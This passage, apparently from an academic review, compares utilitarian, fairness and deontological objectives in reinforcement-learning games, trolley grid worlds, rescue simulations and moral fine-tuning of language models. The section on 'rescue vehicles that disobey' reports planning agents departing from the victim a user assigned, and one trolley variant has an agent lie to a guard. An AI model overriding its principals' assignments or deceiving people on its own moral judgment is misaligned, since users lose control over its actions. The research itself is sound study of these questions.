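The Gini coefficient is 0 when all agents eat the same number of apples, and with seven agents it can't exceed 0.86. When the agents were trained on the sum, only two of the seven learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or did nothing. If those two ate everything, a Gini coefficient of 0.8 means that one of them ate about four fifths of it. Utilitarians needn't object to a few agents eating most of the apples, and the altruistic agents in McKee and colleagues' study reached their highest HarvestPatch total that way. But here the group ate only a third as much as the fair agents, so it failed by the utilitarian standard as well.

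*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* attributes the result to poor credit assignment under the sum, which traps agents in specialised roles. With the logarithm, each update takes how much better or worse than expected an action turned out for each agent, divides that figure by the agent's expected return, and adds up the results. If a harvester expects 20 apples and an idle agent expects 1, an unexpected apple for the idle agent counts as much as twenty for the harvester. The idle agent therefore gets a strong signal when it tries harvesting, and variation in the harvester's returns adds little noise.

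A further comparison supports this explanation. Agents ate even more apples when they weighted the logarithms of others' returns by 0.7 instead of 1, and the group with full weights ate the fewest of all the fair groups. As in Guo and colleagues' Clean Up runs, giving others less than full weight helped, apart from any benefit of equality.

The threefold gap is therefore weak evidence that fairness raises the total. The episodes were short, and apples grew back fast enough that seven agents hardly had to compete for them. *Altruism and Fair Objective* acknowledges this and suggests testing the utilitarian objective with stronger algorithms.

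In June, the same team, Xu and colleagues, did so using two methods, HATRPO and HAPPO, in which the agents update one after another in random order. Each agent takes account of the updates already made and changes its policy only a little at a time. The utilitarian baselines learned from the total reward, and the fair versions used α-fairness with α at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The agents played 500-step episodes of Clean Up and Common Harvest, a version of Harvest.

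In Common Harvest, agents trained with each method learned to keep apples growing until the end of the episode. Those trained with the fair versions had lower Gini coefficients and ate slightly more apples than those trained with the baselines. In Clean Up, a higher α again went with more equality, but Xu and colleagues describe the advantage in apples as minimal. They report the totals only as learning curves, with shaded bands that show variation within a moving window of training, so one can't tell whether such small differences would appear again if the experiment were repeated. The safest conclusion is that fairness did not visibly reduce the total in either environment. The large gain from the earlier experiment mostly disappeared once the utilitarian agents had a better algorithm, though the longer episodes may also have contributed.

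A high α also made training less stable. The algorithm divides each agent's figure by its expected return raised to the power α, so at α = 1.5 an agent expecting 9 apples counts 1/27 as much as one expecting 1. Training then depends almost entirely on the worst learners. If they explore badly, every agent's updates become erratic, and fair HAPPO's performance dropped sharply at times in Clean Up with α at 1.5.

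Xu and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of their method never lowers the fair objective and approaches a Nash equilibrium. The proof requires positive rewards and agents that can see the full state, and the equilibrium may not be the best one. In the stag hunt where both hunters get 3 from hare, a hunter who switches to stag alone gets 0. The switch lowers the product of their rewards from 9 to 0 and the minimum from 3 to 0, so hunters who maximise either one can get stuck on hare, just as utilitarian hunters do.

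A clearer drawback appears where learning is easier. In *FairDICE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a single agent with three objectives instead of several agents. The agent moves through four connected rooms with three goals, and reaching a goal rewards only that goal's objective. It learned from 300 recorded journeys of an agent that moved at random. They measured equality with Jain's index, which is the square of the total return divided by the product of the number of objectives and the sum of the squared returns. The index is 1 when all the returns are equal and 1/3 when one of the three objectives gets everything.

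| Policy | Total return | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.024 | 0.710 |
| Maximise the sum | 0.086 | 0.500 |
| Maximise Nash welfare | 0.082 | 0.996 |

The utilitarian policy favoured the nearest goal, and the fair one spread its visits over all three. Near-perfect equality reduced the total by 0.004, or about 5%. This loss depends on the layout because discounting reduces the reward for a distant goal, so moving the other two goals further away would make the loss larger.

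## Trolley and rescue tasks where the greatest total breaks a norm

All the welfare functions in the previous section judge an action only by the payoffs it leads to, not by how those payoffs came about. Suppose a doctor has five patients who will die without transplants, and a healthy visitor whose organs would save all five. Killing the visitor would leave four more people alive than doing nothing, so it is better by a simple count of lives, but most people think it would be a terrible wrong. The objection from rights is that maximising a total can permit, and even require, wronging one person to benefit others.

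Robert Nozick gave the objection a strict form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Like Rawls, he argued that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons, but he concluded that rights are side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person however much good would follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates this with a killer, W, who is about to murder X, Y and Z. If A can stop W only by killing B, A must not kill B, even though doing so would mean fewer murders.

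If a designer writes a right into the reward by subtracting a penalty for every murder, whoever commits it, the agent will kill B to prevent three other murders, because one penalty is better than three. Counting only the agent's own murders fixes that case, but the agent would still commit one now to avoid committing three later. With any finite penalty, the agent will also commit a murder that raises the rest of its reward by more than the penalty.

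### Trolleys on a grid

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) turned the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway trolley, into small grid worlds. The trolley moves right at every step and will hit a group of 1 to 10 people unless the agent intervenes. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns onto a side track and hits one bystander instead. In the "double" version, two people are on the side track, and the agent can also push a large man in front of the trolley, which stops it but harms him.

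The utilitarian reward is minus the number of people harmed. The deontological reward counts only harm that the agent causes, and it treats pushing someone as worse than diverting the trolley. The double version has these rewards:

| Reward | Push the man | Switch tracks | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Ecoffet and Lehman report no separate run with the utilitarian reward alone, but we can work out its best policy from the table. With five people on the track, the agent loses 1 by pushing, 2 by switching and 5 by doing nothing, so it should push the man. It should push him whenever more than one person is on the track, and in the classic version it should flip the switch under the same condition. In another version, a guard protects the man and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push. The utilitarian reward doesn't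 penalize lying, so the agent should lie and push. An agent with only the deontological reward should do nothing, even with ten people on the track.

The trolley task has only one decision-maker, so it is not a social dilemma. The people on the tracks take no actions, but the reward still includes their welfare, which makes it closer to Bentham's "everyone affected" than a sum over players is.

### Theories without a common scale

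Ecoffet and Lehman assume that the designer is unsure which of the two theories is right and has some credence, or degree of belief, in each. The obvious way to combine the theories is to multiply each one's reward by the designer's credence in it and add the results.

In the classic version, switching gives −1 under both theories, while doing nothing gives −X under the utilitarian theory and 0 under the deontological one. At equal credence, the agent switches when X is above 2. But the deontological −1 is arbitrary. If the designer changes it to −10, the deontological theory still ranks the actions the same way, but the agent switches only when X is above 11, which never happens. The robots sharing a charger also lacked an exchange rate between their points, but here the exchange rate would have to be between moral theories, and it isn't clear that one exists.

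Ecoffet and Lehman therefore look for a voting method that gives each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever units its reward uses.

#### Nash voting

In Nash voting, each theory has its own neural network, which votes for or against every action. These votes draw on a fixed budget. The agent weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total. Each network learns to vote so as to earn the most reward under its own theory, so training searches for a Nash equilibrium between the networks.

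With a budget of 1 and credences of 40% for utilitarianism and 60% for deontology, the utilitarian network in the classic version spends its whole budget on switching, for a weighted vote of 0.4. The deontological network spends its whole budget on doing nothing, for a weighted vote of 0.6, so the trolley stays on course whether X is 2 or 10. Neither network gains by saving budget, because there is no later decision to spend it on. When Ecoffet and Lehman put two trolley problems in each episode and kept the second X hidden, the networks learned to save some budget if little was at stake in the first.

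Nash voting also never leads the agent to switch in the double version, although switching is a reasonable compromise. The network with the higher credence can always force the option its theory ranks highest, so the agent either pushes or does nothing. This happens partly because each network is trained against a fixed opposing theory. When Ecoffet and Lehman varied the opposing theory during training, the agent sometimes switched.

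#### Variance voting

Variance voting prevents tactical voting by calculating the votes directly from each theory's estimated values. For each theory, the agent takes the value of an action, subtracts the average over all actions, and divides by the typical spread of that theory's values across the situations the agent meets. It then weights each result by its credence in the theory and adds them up. Multiplying all of a theory's rewards by ten also multiplies the spread by ten, so the vote stays the same.

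The next table shows the calculation for the double version with X = 6 and equal credences. For simplicity, the calculation treats the choice as a single step and assumes that X is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10. This gives a spread of 2.29 for the utilitarian values and 1.70 for the deontological ones.

| | Push the man | Switch tracks | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian value minus average | 2 | 1 | −3 |
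| Divided by spread | 0.88 | 0.44 | −1.31 |
| Deontological value minus average | −2.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Divided by spread | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Combined vote | −0.25 | 0.41 | −0.17 |

Switching wins, and at X = 6 it does so for any utilitarian credence between about 25% and 80%. The trained agents behaved broadly the same way, switching when the two credences were fairly similar, and more readily as X rose.

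The weakness of variance voting is that adding an option neither theory would choose can change the agent's decision. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button to the classic version, worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never pressed it, but did nothing in many cases where it had previously switched. The button increases the spread of utilitarian values far more than the spread of deontological ones, which shrinks the utilitarian vote on the other options. Under the same simplifying assumptions, sacrificing one person to save ten requires a utilitarian credence of 37% without the button and 78% with it.

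The button did not affect Nash voting. A designer could also delete any option that every theory ranks below another, but the problem would return if someone added a theory that favoured doomsday, even with a tiny credence. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem suggests there may be no complete solution. Under the theorem, a deterministic voting rule must either let one voter dictate the result, sometimes choose an option that everyone ranks below another, or let irrelevant options affect the result.

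In the guard version, an agent trained with ordinary Q-learning often lied to the guard and then didn't push, which is pointless for the utilitarian and worse than doing nothing for the deontologist. Q-learning calculates each theory's values as if that theory's best action will follow, so the lie scored well under the utilitarian theory, but the deontological vote then blocked the push. Ecoffet and Lehman solved this by updating each theory's values with the action that the combined vote selects.

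These experiments show how the voting rules behave, but they provide little evidence of how reliably agents can learn them, because Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once. Where training never settled, mostly under Nash voting, they published the plot they judged most representative of the equilibrium. Neither rule gives anyone a right in Nozick's sense, because the large man's protection depends on the designer's credence in deontology. In the worked example, he loses that protection once credence in utilitarianism passes 80%.

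### Rescue vehicles that disobey

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) study a conflict between doing the most good and carrying out an assigned task. A rescue vehicle moves around a 20 × 20 grid with five victims, five 4 × 4 hazard zones and a safe haven in one corner. The user assigns it one victim to rescue. The vehicle can carry two people at a time, and nobody can rescue a victim who has waited more than 45 time units. Entering a hazard cell violates a norm.

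The agents plan and do not learn. Each starts with the same plan for reaching the assigned victim, and a fixed rule determines when it changes that plan. The utilitarian agent may make a detour for another victim within five cells. The deontic agent makes no such detours but avoids hazards. The utilitarian-deontic agent may make these detours and also avoids hazards. The dutiful agent does the same, but also checks that it can still reach the assigned victim in time. An amoral agent follows the original plan.

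Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran every agent on the same 1,000 random maps under two conditions. In one, entering a hazard cell took six time units instead of one. In the other, it took no extra time but still counted as a violation.

| Agent | Assigned rescues completed, slow hazards | Assigned rescues completed, no slowdown | Violates the hazard norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 72.6% | 100% | Yes |
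| Utilitarian | Lowest of the five | 63.3% | Yes, most often with slow hazards |
| Deontic | 81.3% | 81.1% | Never |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Low | 50.7% | Never |
| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% | Never |

With slow hazards, the utilitarian agent rescued substantially more victims than the amoral one. The utilitarian-deontic agent rescued more than either the utilitarian or the deontic agent, and the dutiful agent rescued the most. Without the slowdown, the dutiful agent averaged 1.54 victims per map and the utilitarian-deontic agent 1.36.

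The utilitarian agent tested by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues is unusually short-sighted, though they take the slow-hazard results as a sign of the limits of purely utilitarian reasoning. Its utility function adds 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, and subtracts 100 for each death, with further deductions for time and exposure to hazards. The agent decides whether to make a detour by comparing its current utility with its utility immediately after the extra pickup. Picking up a victim five clear cells away adds 50 points and subtracts 5, so the agent goes. The comparison leaves out the 100 points it would lose if the delay later caused the assigned victim's death.

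In the experiment's illustration, the utilitarian agent collects Sheila and so loses John, its assigned victim. The dutiful agent rescues John and then has time to rescue a third victim, Max. A utilitarian who looked further ahead would prefer the dutiful agent's plan because it saves more people. The results with slow hazards are therefore much stronger evidence against greedy calculation than against the aim of saving as many people as possible.

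The slowdown also means that following the norm and maximizing the total largely require the same behavior. The amoral agent missed more than a quarter of its assigned victims because it wasted time in hazards, and anyone who wanted to save lives would have driven round them.

Without a slowdown, the amoral agent always arrived in time, since the two furthest cells on the map are only 38 moves apart. The deontic agent failed on 18.9% of maps. Allowing for overlaps, the hazard zones cover about 18% of the grid, so if victims appear at random, most of these failures were probably victims inside a hazard zone whom the agent refused to fetch. These victims died because of the norm, which benefited nobody in the simulation. The norm may also explain why the utilitarian-deontic agent completed fewer assigned rescues than the purely utilitarian one, which could drive straight through the hazard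 zones.

### What a utilitarian can reply

Utilitarians usually respond to the transplant case by counting more of the consequences. If doctors killed visitors for their organs, people would stay away from hospitals, and many more than five might die. A real doctor also couldn't be sure the killing would stay secret or the transplants would work. The dutiful agent's success fits this reply on a small scale, because the agent saved more people by keeping a commitment than the others did by taking the nearest opportunity.

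The reply depends on a later loss of trust in the agent, which the trolley grids don't model. The episode ends after the crash, and the utilitarian reward counts only the people the trolley hits. A designer could add the loss of trust, but a learning agent might not learn to account for it, because it is delayed and depends on many people's behaviour. The same conditions made it hard for agents in Cleanup to learn the value of cleaning. An agent with the right objective could still learn to push the man, because the immediate harm count is a much clearer signal.

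A rule utilitarian's rules, which helped two hunters coordinate, can also protect people from an agent's mistakes about when an exception is worthwhile. Roff describes the standard difficulty, which arises when breaking a rule would clearly do more good. Someone who keeps the rule can be accused of "rule worship", but someone who breaks it is back to judging single acts.

In the rescue task, avoiding hazards is a good general rule when they slow the vehicle down and a pointless one when they don't. A rule utilitarian would probably prefer "avoid hazards unless the victim is inside one" in the first condition and would drop the rule in the second. Neither experiment tests this approach, because the designers wrote all the rules and no agent could choose among them.

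Some utilitarians accept the verdict instead, and scores from a grid world can't show whether they are right. They point out that if the six people in the transplant case didn't know which of them was healthy, each would have a five in six chance of surviving under a policy of killing the visitor and a one in six chance otherwise. This is Harsanyi's argument from impartial choice again, and Rawls's reply applies to it too. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* asks critics for a positive reason to treat trade-offs between lives differently from trade-offs within one. Nozick's answer is that each person has only one life, with its own aims, so a gain to someone else doesn't compensate them for losing it.

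### Maximising within limits

One argument for a hard constraint is about moral status, since a person who may be killed whenever that would save enough others has no real protection. Another is practical, because a constraint still holds when the agent has miscalculated the total. But an absolute ban looks hard to defend if killing one person would save a million, and Nozick left open whether rights give way to avoid a catastrophe. Anyone who thinks they do has to specify how many lives must be at stake.

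The natural way to write a constraint in reinforcement learning is to maximise the reward only over policies that satisfy it. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do this with a constraint written in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In their system the duties also come from maximising a value, so the agent has two value functions, one of them implicit.

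A more common method gives each violation a numerical weight and limits the expected total per episode. This is weaker than a side constraint, since a limit of 0.01 on a violation with weight 1 allows the agent to commit it in one episode out of a hundred.

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares constrained training with a simple penalty on trolley-style tasks. It ranks the norms and gives each a weight large enough to outweigh all the norms below it combined. In one task, five people die if the agent does nothing, three if it flips a switch and one if it pushes a bystander. If "cause no personal harm" ranks above "minimise deaths", the weights are 200 and 1. Pushing scores 0.8/201, or about 0.004, because it violates the higher norm and only partly satisfies the lower one. Switching scores 200.4/201, or 0.997, and doing nothing scores 0.995. If the ranking is reversed,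 pushing scores highest, at 0.796.

The agents also had a goal to reach, and their basic reward covered only that goal, the time taken and their own safety. The table gives average scores for the push-or-switch task, where 1 is perfect. In both rankings, harm to humans comes before harm to animals and robots.

| Training | Minimise harm | Avoid personal harm first |
|---|---|---|
| Basic reward only | 0.163 | 0.413 |
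| Random actions | 0.249 | 0.467 |
| Constrained, Lagrangian method | 0.037 | 0.347 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.873 | 0.704 |
| Penalty subtracted from the reward | 0.946 | 0.931 |

The penalty did best here and in every other combination of task and ranking that Rosen and colleagues list. The "minimise harm" column is also the closest to the purely utilitarian run that Ecoffet and Lehman left out, and it suggests that an agent can learn to keep deaths low when its reward clearly favours fewer deaths.

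But even a penalty weighted 200 to 1 lets an agent trade harm for benefit. Under those weights, the agent would accept a 0.5% chance of causing personal harm to prevent all five deaths, which Nozick's constraint forbids. The rescue vehicles that avoided hazards made no such trade-off and never committed a violation, because their rule checked each move before they made it. This was possible because the map marked every hazard cell. To protect people's rights in the same way, a designer would need an equally reliable test for whether an action wrongs someone.

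## Language models trained on the sum of payoffs

The agents in the earlier games began with no knowledge, and what they learned applied only to the game they had played. A language model has learned a great deal from text and can read a description of a new game before it moves. After training on the sum reward in one game, it could in principle add up the payoffs in a different payoff table and choose the action with the highest total. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether a small model does this.

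### Training on one payoff table

The model was Gemma2-2b-it, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. Before each move it received a prompt containing the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 for a lone defector with 0 for the other player) and both players' previous moves. It had to answer "action1" (cooperate) or "action2" (defect). The prompt never mentioned cooperation or the name of the game, because the model's training data probably included text about the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the model might have reproduced.

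The model played against either a fixed tit-for-tat program or a second copy of itself that was learning at the same time. Tennant and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes an answer more likely when it earns more reward than expected and limits how far the model can change in one update. The model updated after each episode, which had five rounds against tit for tat or three against the other model. Each run lasted 1,000 episodes, and they used five random seeds for each reward.

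| Training | Reward for a legal answer |
|---|---|
| Selfish | The model's own payoff |
| Utilitarian | Both payoffs added together: 6, 4 or 2 |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Selfish plus deontological | The model's own payoff, minus 3 for the same violation |

Any answer other than "action1" or "action2" was illegal and earned −6. Under the sum reward, cooperating instead of defecting adds only 2, while giving a legal answer instead of an illegal one adds at least 8, so the early episodes probably taught the model mostly to follow the format. In one in six of the early runs, the model never produced a legal answer, and Tennant and colleagues left such runs out of their analysis.

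Against tit for tat, the utilitarian model learned to cooperate. The deontological model learned to almost never defect against a cooperator. It also learned to cooperate generally, although its reward gave no incentive to cooperate with a defector. The selfish model learned to defect, and the model with the combined reward cooperated and defected about equally often while still avoiding defection against cooperators.

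When two models trained together, the utilitarian ones defected slightly more. A partner that keeps changing is harder to learn from, but these runs also had three rounds per update instead of five, so the models had less experience.

Tennant and colleagues also trained models on the selfish reward for 500 episodes, then switched them to the utilitarian or the deontological reward for the remaining 500. These models only partly stopped defecting. By the end of training they cooperated less than models that had received a moral reward for all 1,000 episodes, though the two groups behaved similarly in later tests.

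### A selfish model that may not look ahead

The selfish model's defection against tit for tat is odd, because it is expensive. Lasting cooperation earns 3 a round, while lasting defection earns 4 once and then 1 a round. With a discount factor of γ, cooperation is worth more when

3/(1 − γ) > 4 + γ/(1 − γ),

which simplifies to γ > 1/3. At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation would be worth 30 and defection 13. Tennant and colleagues describe the defecting policy as a Nash equilibrium against tit for tat, but with these payoffs it is a best reply only for a player who counts the next round at less than a third of the present one.

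The training method may well have produced such a player. PPO for language models usually treats each prompt and answer as a complete episode, and the settings Tennant and colleagues list include no discount factor for later rounds. If the model got credit only for the current round, it was in effect playing the one-shot game, where defection always yields the higher payoff. The result can't prove this, though, because the selfish Q-learner in the two-player experiment had a discount factor of 0.9 and still defected against tit for tat in every run.

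The difference between the selfish and utilitarian models may therefore be due as much to the selfish model's short horizon as to its selfish aim. Under the sum reward, cooperation is the better choice within a single round whatever the partner does, so the utilitarian model could learn it without any foresight. A selfish model that valued later rounds and learned how tit for tat responds would also have cooperated with a tit-for-tat partner. The horizon matters only with partners that retaliate, since a selfish model of any horizon does best to defect against a partner that always cooperates.

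### Four new games

After training, each model played the Prisoner's Dilemma and four games it had not been trained on, in test episodes of five rounds against an opponent that moved at random. The prompts kept the same layout but renamed the actions, with "action3" for cooperate and "action4" for defect. In one of the new games, Iterated Defective Coordination, each player gets 1 if both cooperate, 4 if both defect and 0 if they choose differently. The total payoff is therefore highest when both defect.

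The next table gives the totals in each game. The last two columns show the average total per round for an agent that always makes the same choice, assuming the random opponent cooperates half the time.

| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
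| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time in all five games, whatever its opponent had just done. In Defective Coordination, cooperating produces an average total of 1 point a round, while defecting would produce 4, so the model loses 15 points over a five-round episode. Two such models playing each other would get a total of 2 points a round instead of 8.

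Tennant and colleagues measured performance by regret, the gap between the highest possible moral reward in a game and the reward the model got. The utilitarian model's regret was lower in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma and higher in the other three games, especially Defective Coordination. An agent that always cooperated would show the same pattern, falling short of the highest possible total payoff by 10% in Chicken, 17% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 31% in the Stag Hunt, 50% in Bach or Stravinsky and 88% in Defective Coordination.

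Some of that regret comes from the opponent's random moves. Against such an opponent, a utilitarian does best by always cooperating in the Stag Hunt and in Chicken, and every policy does equally well in Bach or Stravinsky. Only Defective Coordination could distinguish a model that maximises total welfare from one that always cooperates, and the model cooperated in that game.

Cooperating would be right even there if the model expected its partner to cooperate with a probability above 0.8. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating gives an expected total of 2p and defecting gives 8(1 − p). But the utilitarian model also cooperated after its partner had defected, when a model with that expectation would presumably have become less sure.

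### Welfare or habit

Tennant and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have learned a bias towards cooperation because cooperation was always best in the game it trained on, or it may have been unable to take account of its opponent's previous move.

Poor memory is a weak explanation for the utilitarian model's errors in Defective Coordination. Defecting is the best reply to a random opponent in that game whatever happened in the previous round, so a model with no memory could have played correctly. The deontological model also started from the same Gemma model, and it did use the previous move, since it mostly defected after a defection and almost never after cooperation. The utilitarian model probably ignored the previous move because that move was never relevant to its reward.

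A bias fits the evidence much better, but it may not have been a bias towards cooperation. "Cooperate" is the experimenters' name for one of the model's two options, and the word never appeared in its prompts. In a separate test, Tennant and colleagues brought back the original action names but swapped their meanings, so that "action1" now meant defect, and the payoff table in the prompt showed the change. A model that added up the payoffs would have switched to "action2", but the models kept choosing the names they had learned. As a result, the selfish model looked very moral, and the utilitarian and deontological ones looked worse.

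The habit was not tied entirely to those names, because it carried over to "action3" and "action4". Another test suggests that the order of the options matters. Reversing only the rows of the payoff table, or only the columns, made little difference. When both were reversed, the selfish model appeared more cooperative than the utilitarian and deontological ones, although the payoffs and the meanings of the names had not changed.

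Prompts without a payoff table support the same conclusion. Tennant and colleagues told the models that they were playing a game and had to choose "action3" or "action4", without giving any payoffs. Most models still favoured one action, choosing it over 80% of the time, often in a pattern that resembled their play in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They may have carried a moral attitude into the new situation or, as Tennant and colleagues acknowledge, just picked the lower number. In a more natural prompt, two flatmates each decide whether to clean the flat or wait for the other to do it. The utilitarian model's choices were closer to random here, with some leaning towards cleaning.

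Together, these tests suggest that the model learned which option to pick rather than how to maximise welfare. Training used a single payoff table, so the model could earn the highest possible reward by always answering "action1", without reading the payoffs. The prompts may also have discouraged it from adding up the payoffs, because they all asked which action would "achieve the highest possible score in points", which most readers would take to mean the player's own score.

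The two-player experiment had the same ambiguity, since a utilitarian reward and a reward for choosing "cooperate" led to the same behaviour. More varied training could separate them. For example, training could be split evenly between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Defective Coordination, with a random partner. Always cooperating would then earn an average total of 3, always defecting would earn 3.5, and choosing according to the payoffs would earn 4.5. Shuffling the names and the order of the table would remove the remaining shortcuts. A larger model might also generalise better from one game, but we can't tell from this experiment.

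### Knowing what others receive

Computing the sum reward requires knowing what every agent received, which is easy to overlook when a table lists the payoffs. Tennant and colleagues point out that a utilitarian agent must observe both players' payoffs at each step or have a reliable estimate of them, while their deontological norm needs only a record of the opponent's last move.

In a simulated game, the designer can compute the reward from the payoffs. In a real negotiation, an agent arranging a delivery date for a shop may know the shop's costs but not the supplier's. If it asks, the supplier may exaggerate, like the robots that reported their own rewards to a controller. A rough estimate is sometimes enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, so a utilitarian agent will correctly cooperate as long as it estimates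 its partner's gain at more than 1. When the loss and gain are closer in size, a small error can reverse the decision.

The norm is easier to implement because the designer does the difficult part beforehand, by deciding which actions count as defection. That decision can be wrong for a new situation. In Defective Coordination, the rule against defecting on a cooperator forbids the action that would give both players the most. The deontological model's low regret there shows that it followed the rule, which benefited neither player.

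Defecting against defectors did help it, however. If it had defected after every defection and cooperated after every cooperative move, its average total against a random opponent would have been 2.5 a round, well below 4 but more than the 1 that comes from always cooperating. By the utilitarian standard, a model trained on a norm would then have beaten the model trained on total welfare.

### Cooperation without moral training

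A language model may cooperate before anyone gives it a moral reward, so a designer needs to know what training has to change. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a series of economic games that other researchers had used with people. One was a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing.

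| Choice in the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% |
| Cooperates after the other cooperated | 31% | 98% |
| Cooperates after the other defected | 6% | 2% |

People cooperated more as the payoff for mutual cooperation rose, while GPT-4o cooperated about equally often throughout. One set of payoffs shows that GPT-4o was not behaving as a utilitarian, though it could be mistaken for one. In that set, mutual cooperation gave each player 45 points, mutual defection gave each 15, and a lone defector got 90 while the cooperator got 10. The total was therefore higher when one player defected (100 points) than when both cooperated (90).

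A utilitarian who moves second should defect if the first player cooperated, because the total payoff is then 100 instead of 90. If the first player defected, the utilitarian should cooperate, because the total is then 100 instead of 30. GPT-4o nearly always did the opposite, cooperating in 90% of cases after cooperation and 2% after defection, which looks much more like reciprocity.

The model's cooperation also varied across settings. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, in MORALSIM, a set of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pool, which grows and is then divided equally. With neutral descriptions of the games, GPT-4o cooperated only 20% of the time. The games were repeated, half of the fixed opponents always defected,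 and some versions eliminated players whose payoffs were too low. Each of these features could lower cooperation.

Backmann and colleagues then put the same games into stories where one choice was clearly ethical. In one story, two business partners had promised to report their earnings honestly. In another, two companies could make a cleaning product with or without harming the environment. In a third, two developers of language models could respect or violate their users' privacy. The models received no extra training and no explicit goal. The table gives the average share of moral behaviour for five of the nine models.

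| Model | Neutral description | Moral story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

The stories made every model more cooperative, but by very different amounts, and no model always behaved morally. All of them behaved morally less often when low payoffs could eliminate them. For most models, moral behavior was most common when they were partners under a contract and least common in the privacy story. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to newer ones.

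The privacy story also shows how the sum reward can miss what matters. Suppose 100 people would sign up unless both companies violate privacy, and each is worth 1 unit of profit. If both companies respect privacy, they split the new users equally. If only one violates it, that company gets 75% of them. If both violate it, only 60 people sign up, again split equally. The companies' total profit is therefore 100 whether both respect privacy or only one does.

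A model trained on the sum of the two companies' profits would therefore have no reason to respect privacy while its competitor respected it. The users who are harmed have no payoff in the game. Backmann and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the ethical choice directly, so a high morality score does not measure total welfare.

### Training on principles instead of payoffs

Other researchers have tried to give language models a more general ethical aim than a single payoff table can teach. Lu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples instead of rewards. They solved economic games for two kinds of player, wrote out the reasoning and the best choices, and trained GPT-4o to reproduce them. *Homo economicus* maximises its own payoff. *Homo moralis* also asks what would happen if the other player followed the same strategy. Leaving out terms for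 inequality, its utility is

(1 − κ) × (own payoff given what the other will do) + κ × (own payoff if the other did the same),

where κ is the weight on the moral question.

This is a Kantian aim and differs from the sum reward, but it handles Defective Coordination well. Each player gets 4 if both defect and 1 if both cooperate. Against a partner who is sure to defect, *homo moralis* defects at any κ. Against a partner who is sure to cooperate, it values cooperating at 1 and defecting at 4κ, so it defects if κ is above 1/4. Two players with κ above 1/4 therefore both defect and reach the greatest total, for much the same reason that Harsanyi's rule utilitarians both hunt stag.

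Lu and colleagues report that the trained models kept their distinct preferences in other tasks. In dilemmas about self-driving cars, both versions favoured saving more lives. The selfish version became less willing to buy such a car when its own family might be at risk, while the moral version's answers stayed the same.

They also had the models set prices for two competing firms. When the prompt encouraged collusion, untrained GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price, the selfish version charged less, and the moral version charged least. When the prompt emphasised competition, the moral version priced well below the competitive equilibrium. This benefits customers, but the utility function doesn't explain it if the payoffs are the firms' profits, because a seller who asks what would happen if both firms charged the same price has a reason to charge more, up to the monopoly level. The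 moral version may have learned a broader idea of decent behaviour from its training examples than the utility function contains.

#### Utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a model to give utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas written in ordinary language. They had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, choose between two options in each of 680 scenarios, reasoning once as a utilitarian, once as a deontologist and once as a virtue ethicist. In one scenario, a soldier faces a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Claude chose to kill the enemy when reasoning as a utilitarian and refused when reasoning as a deontologist or a virtue ethicist.

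They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about four billion parameters, on 119 scenarios in which the theories disagreed. In utilitarian training, the model gained 3 points for choosing the option that Claude had labelled utilitarian, lost 1 for choosing the other option and lost 3 for an unclear decision. It could gain up to 2 more points by using words associated with utilitarianism. They tested it on 50 unseen dilemmas, with prompts that mentioned no moral theory.

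| Training | Score for the target theory before | Best score after |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

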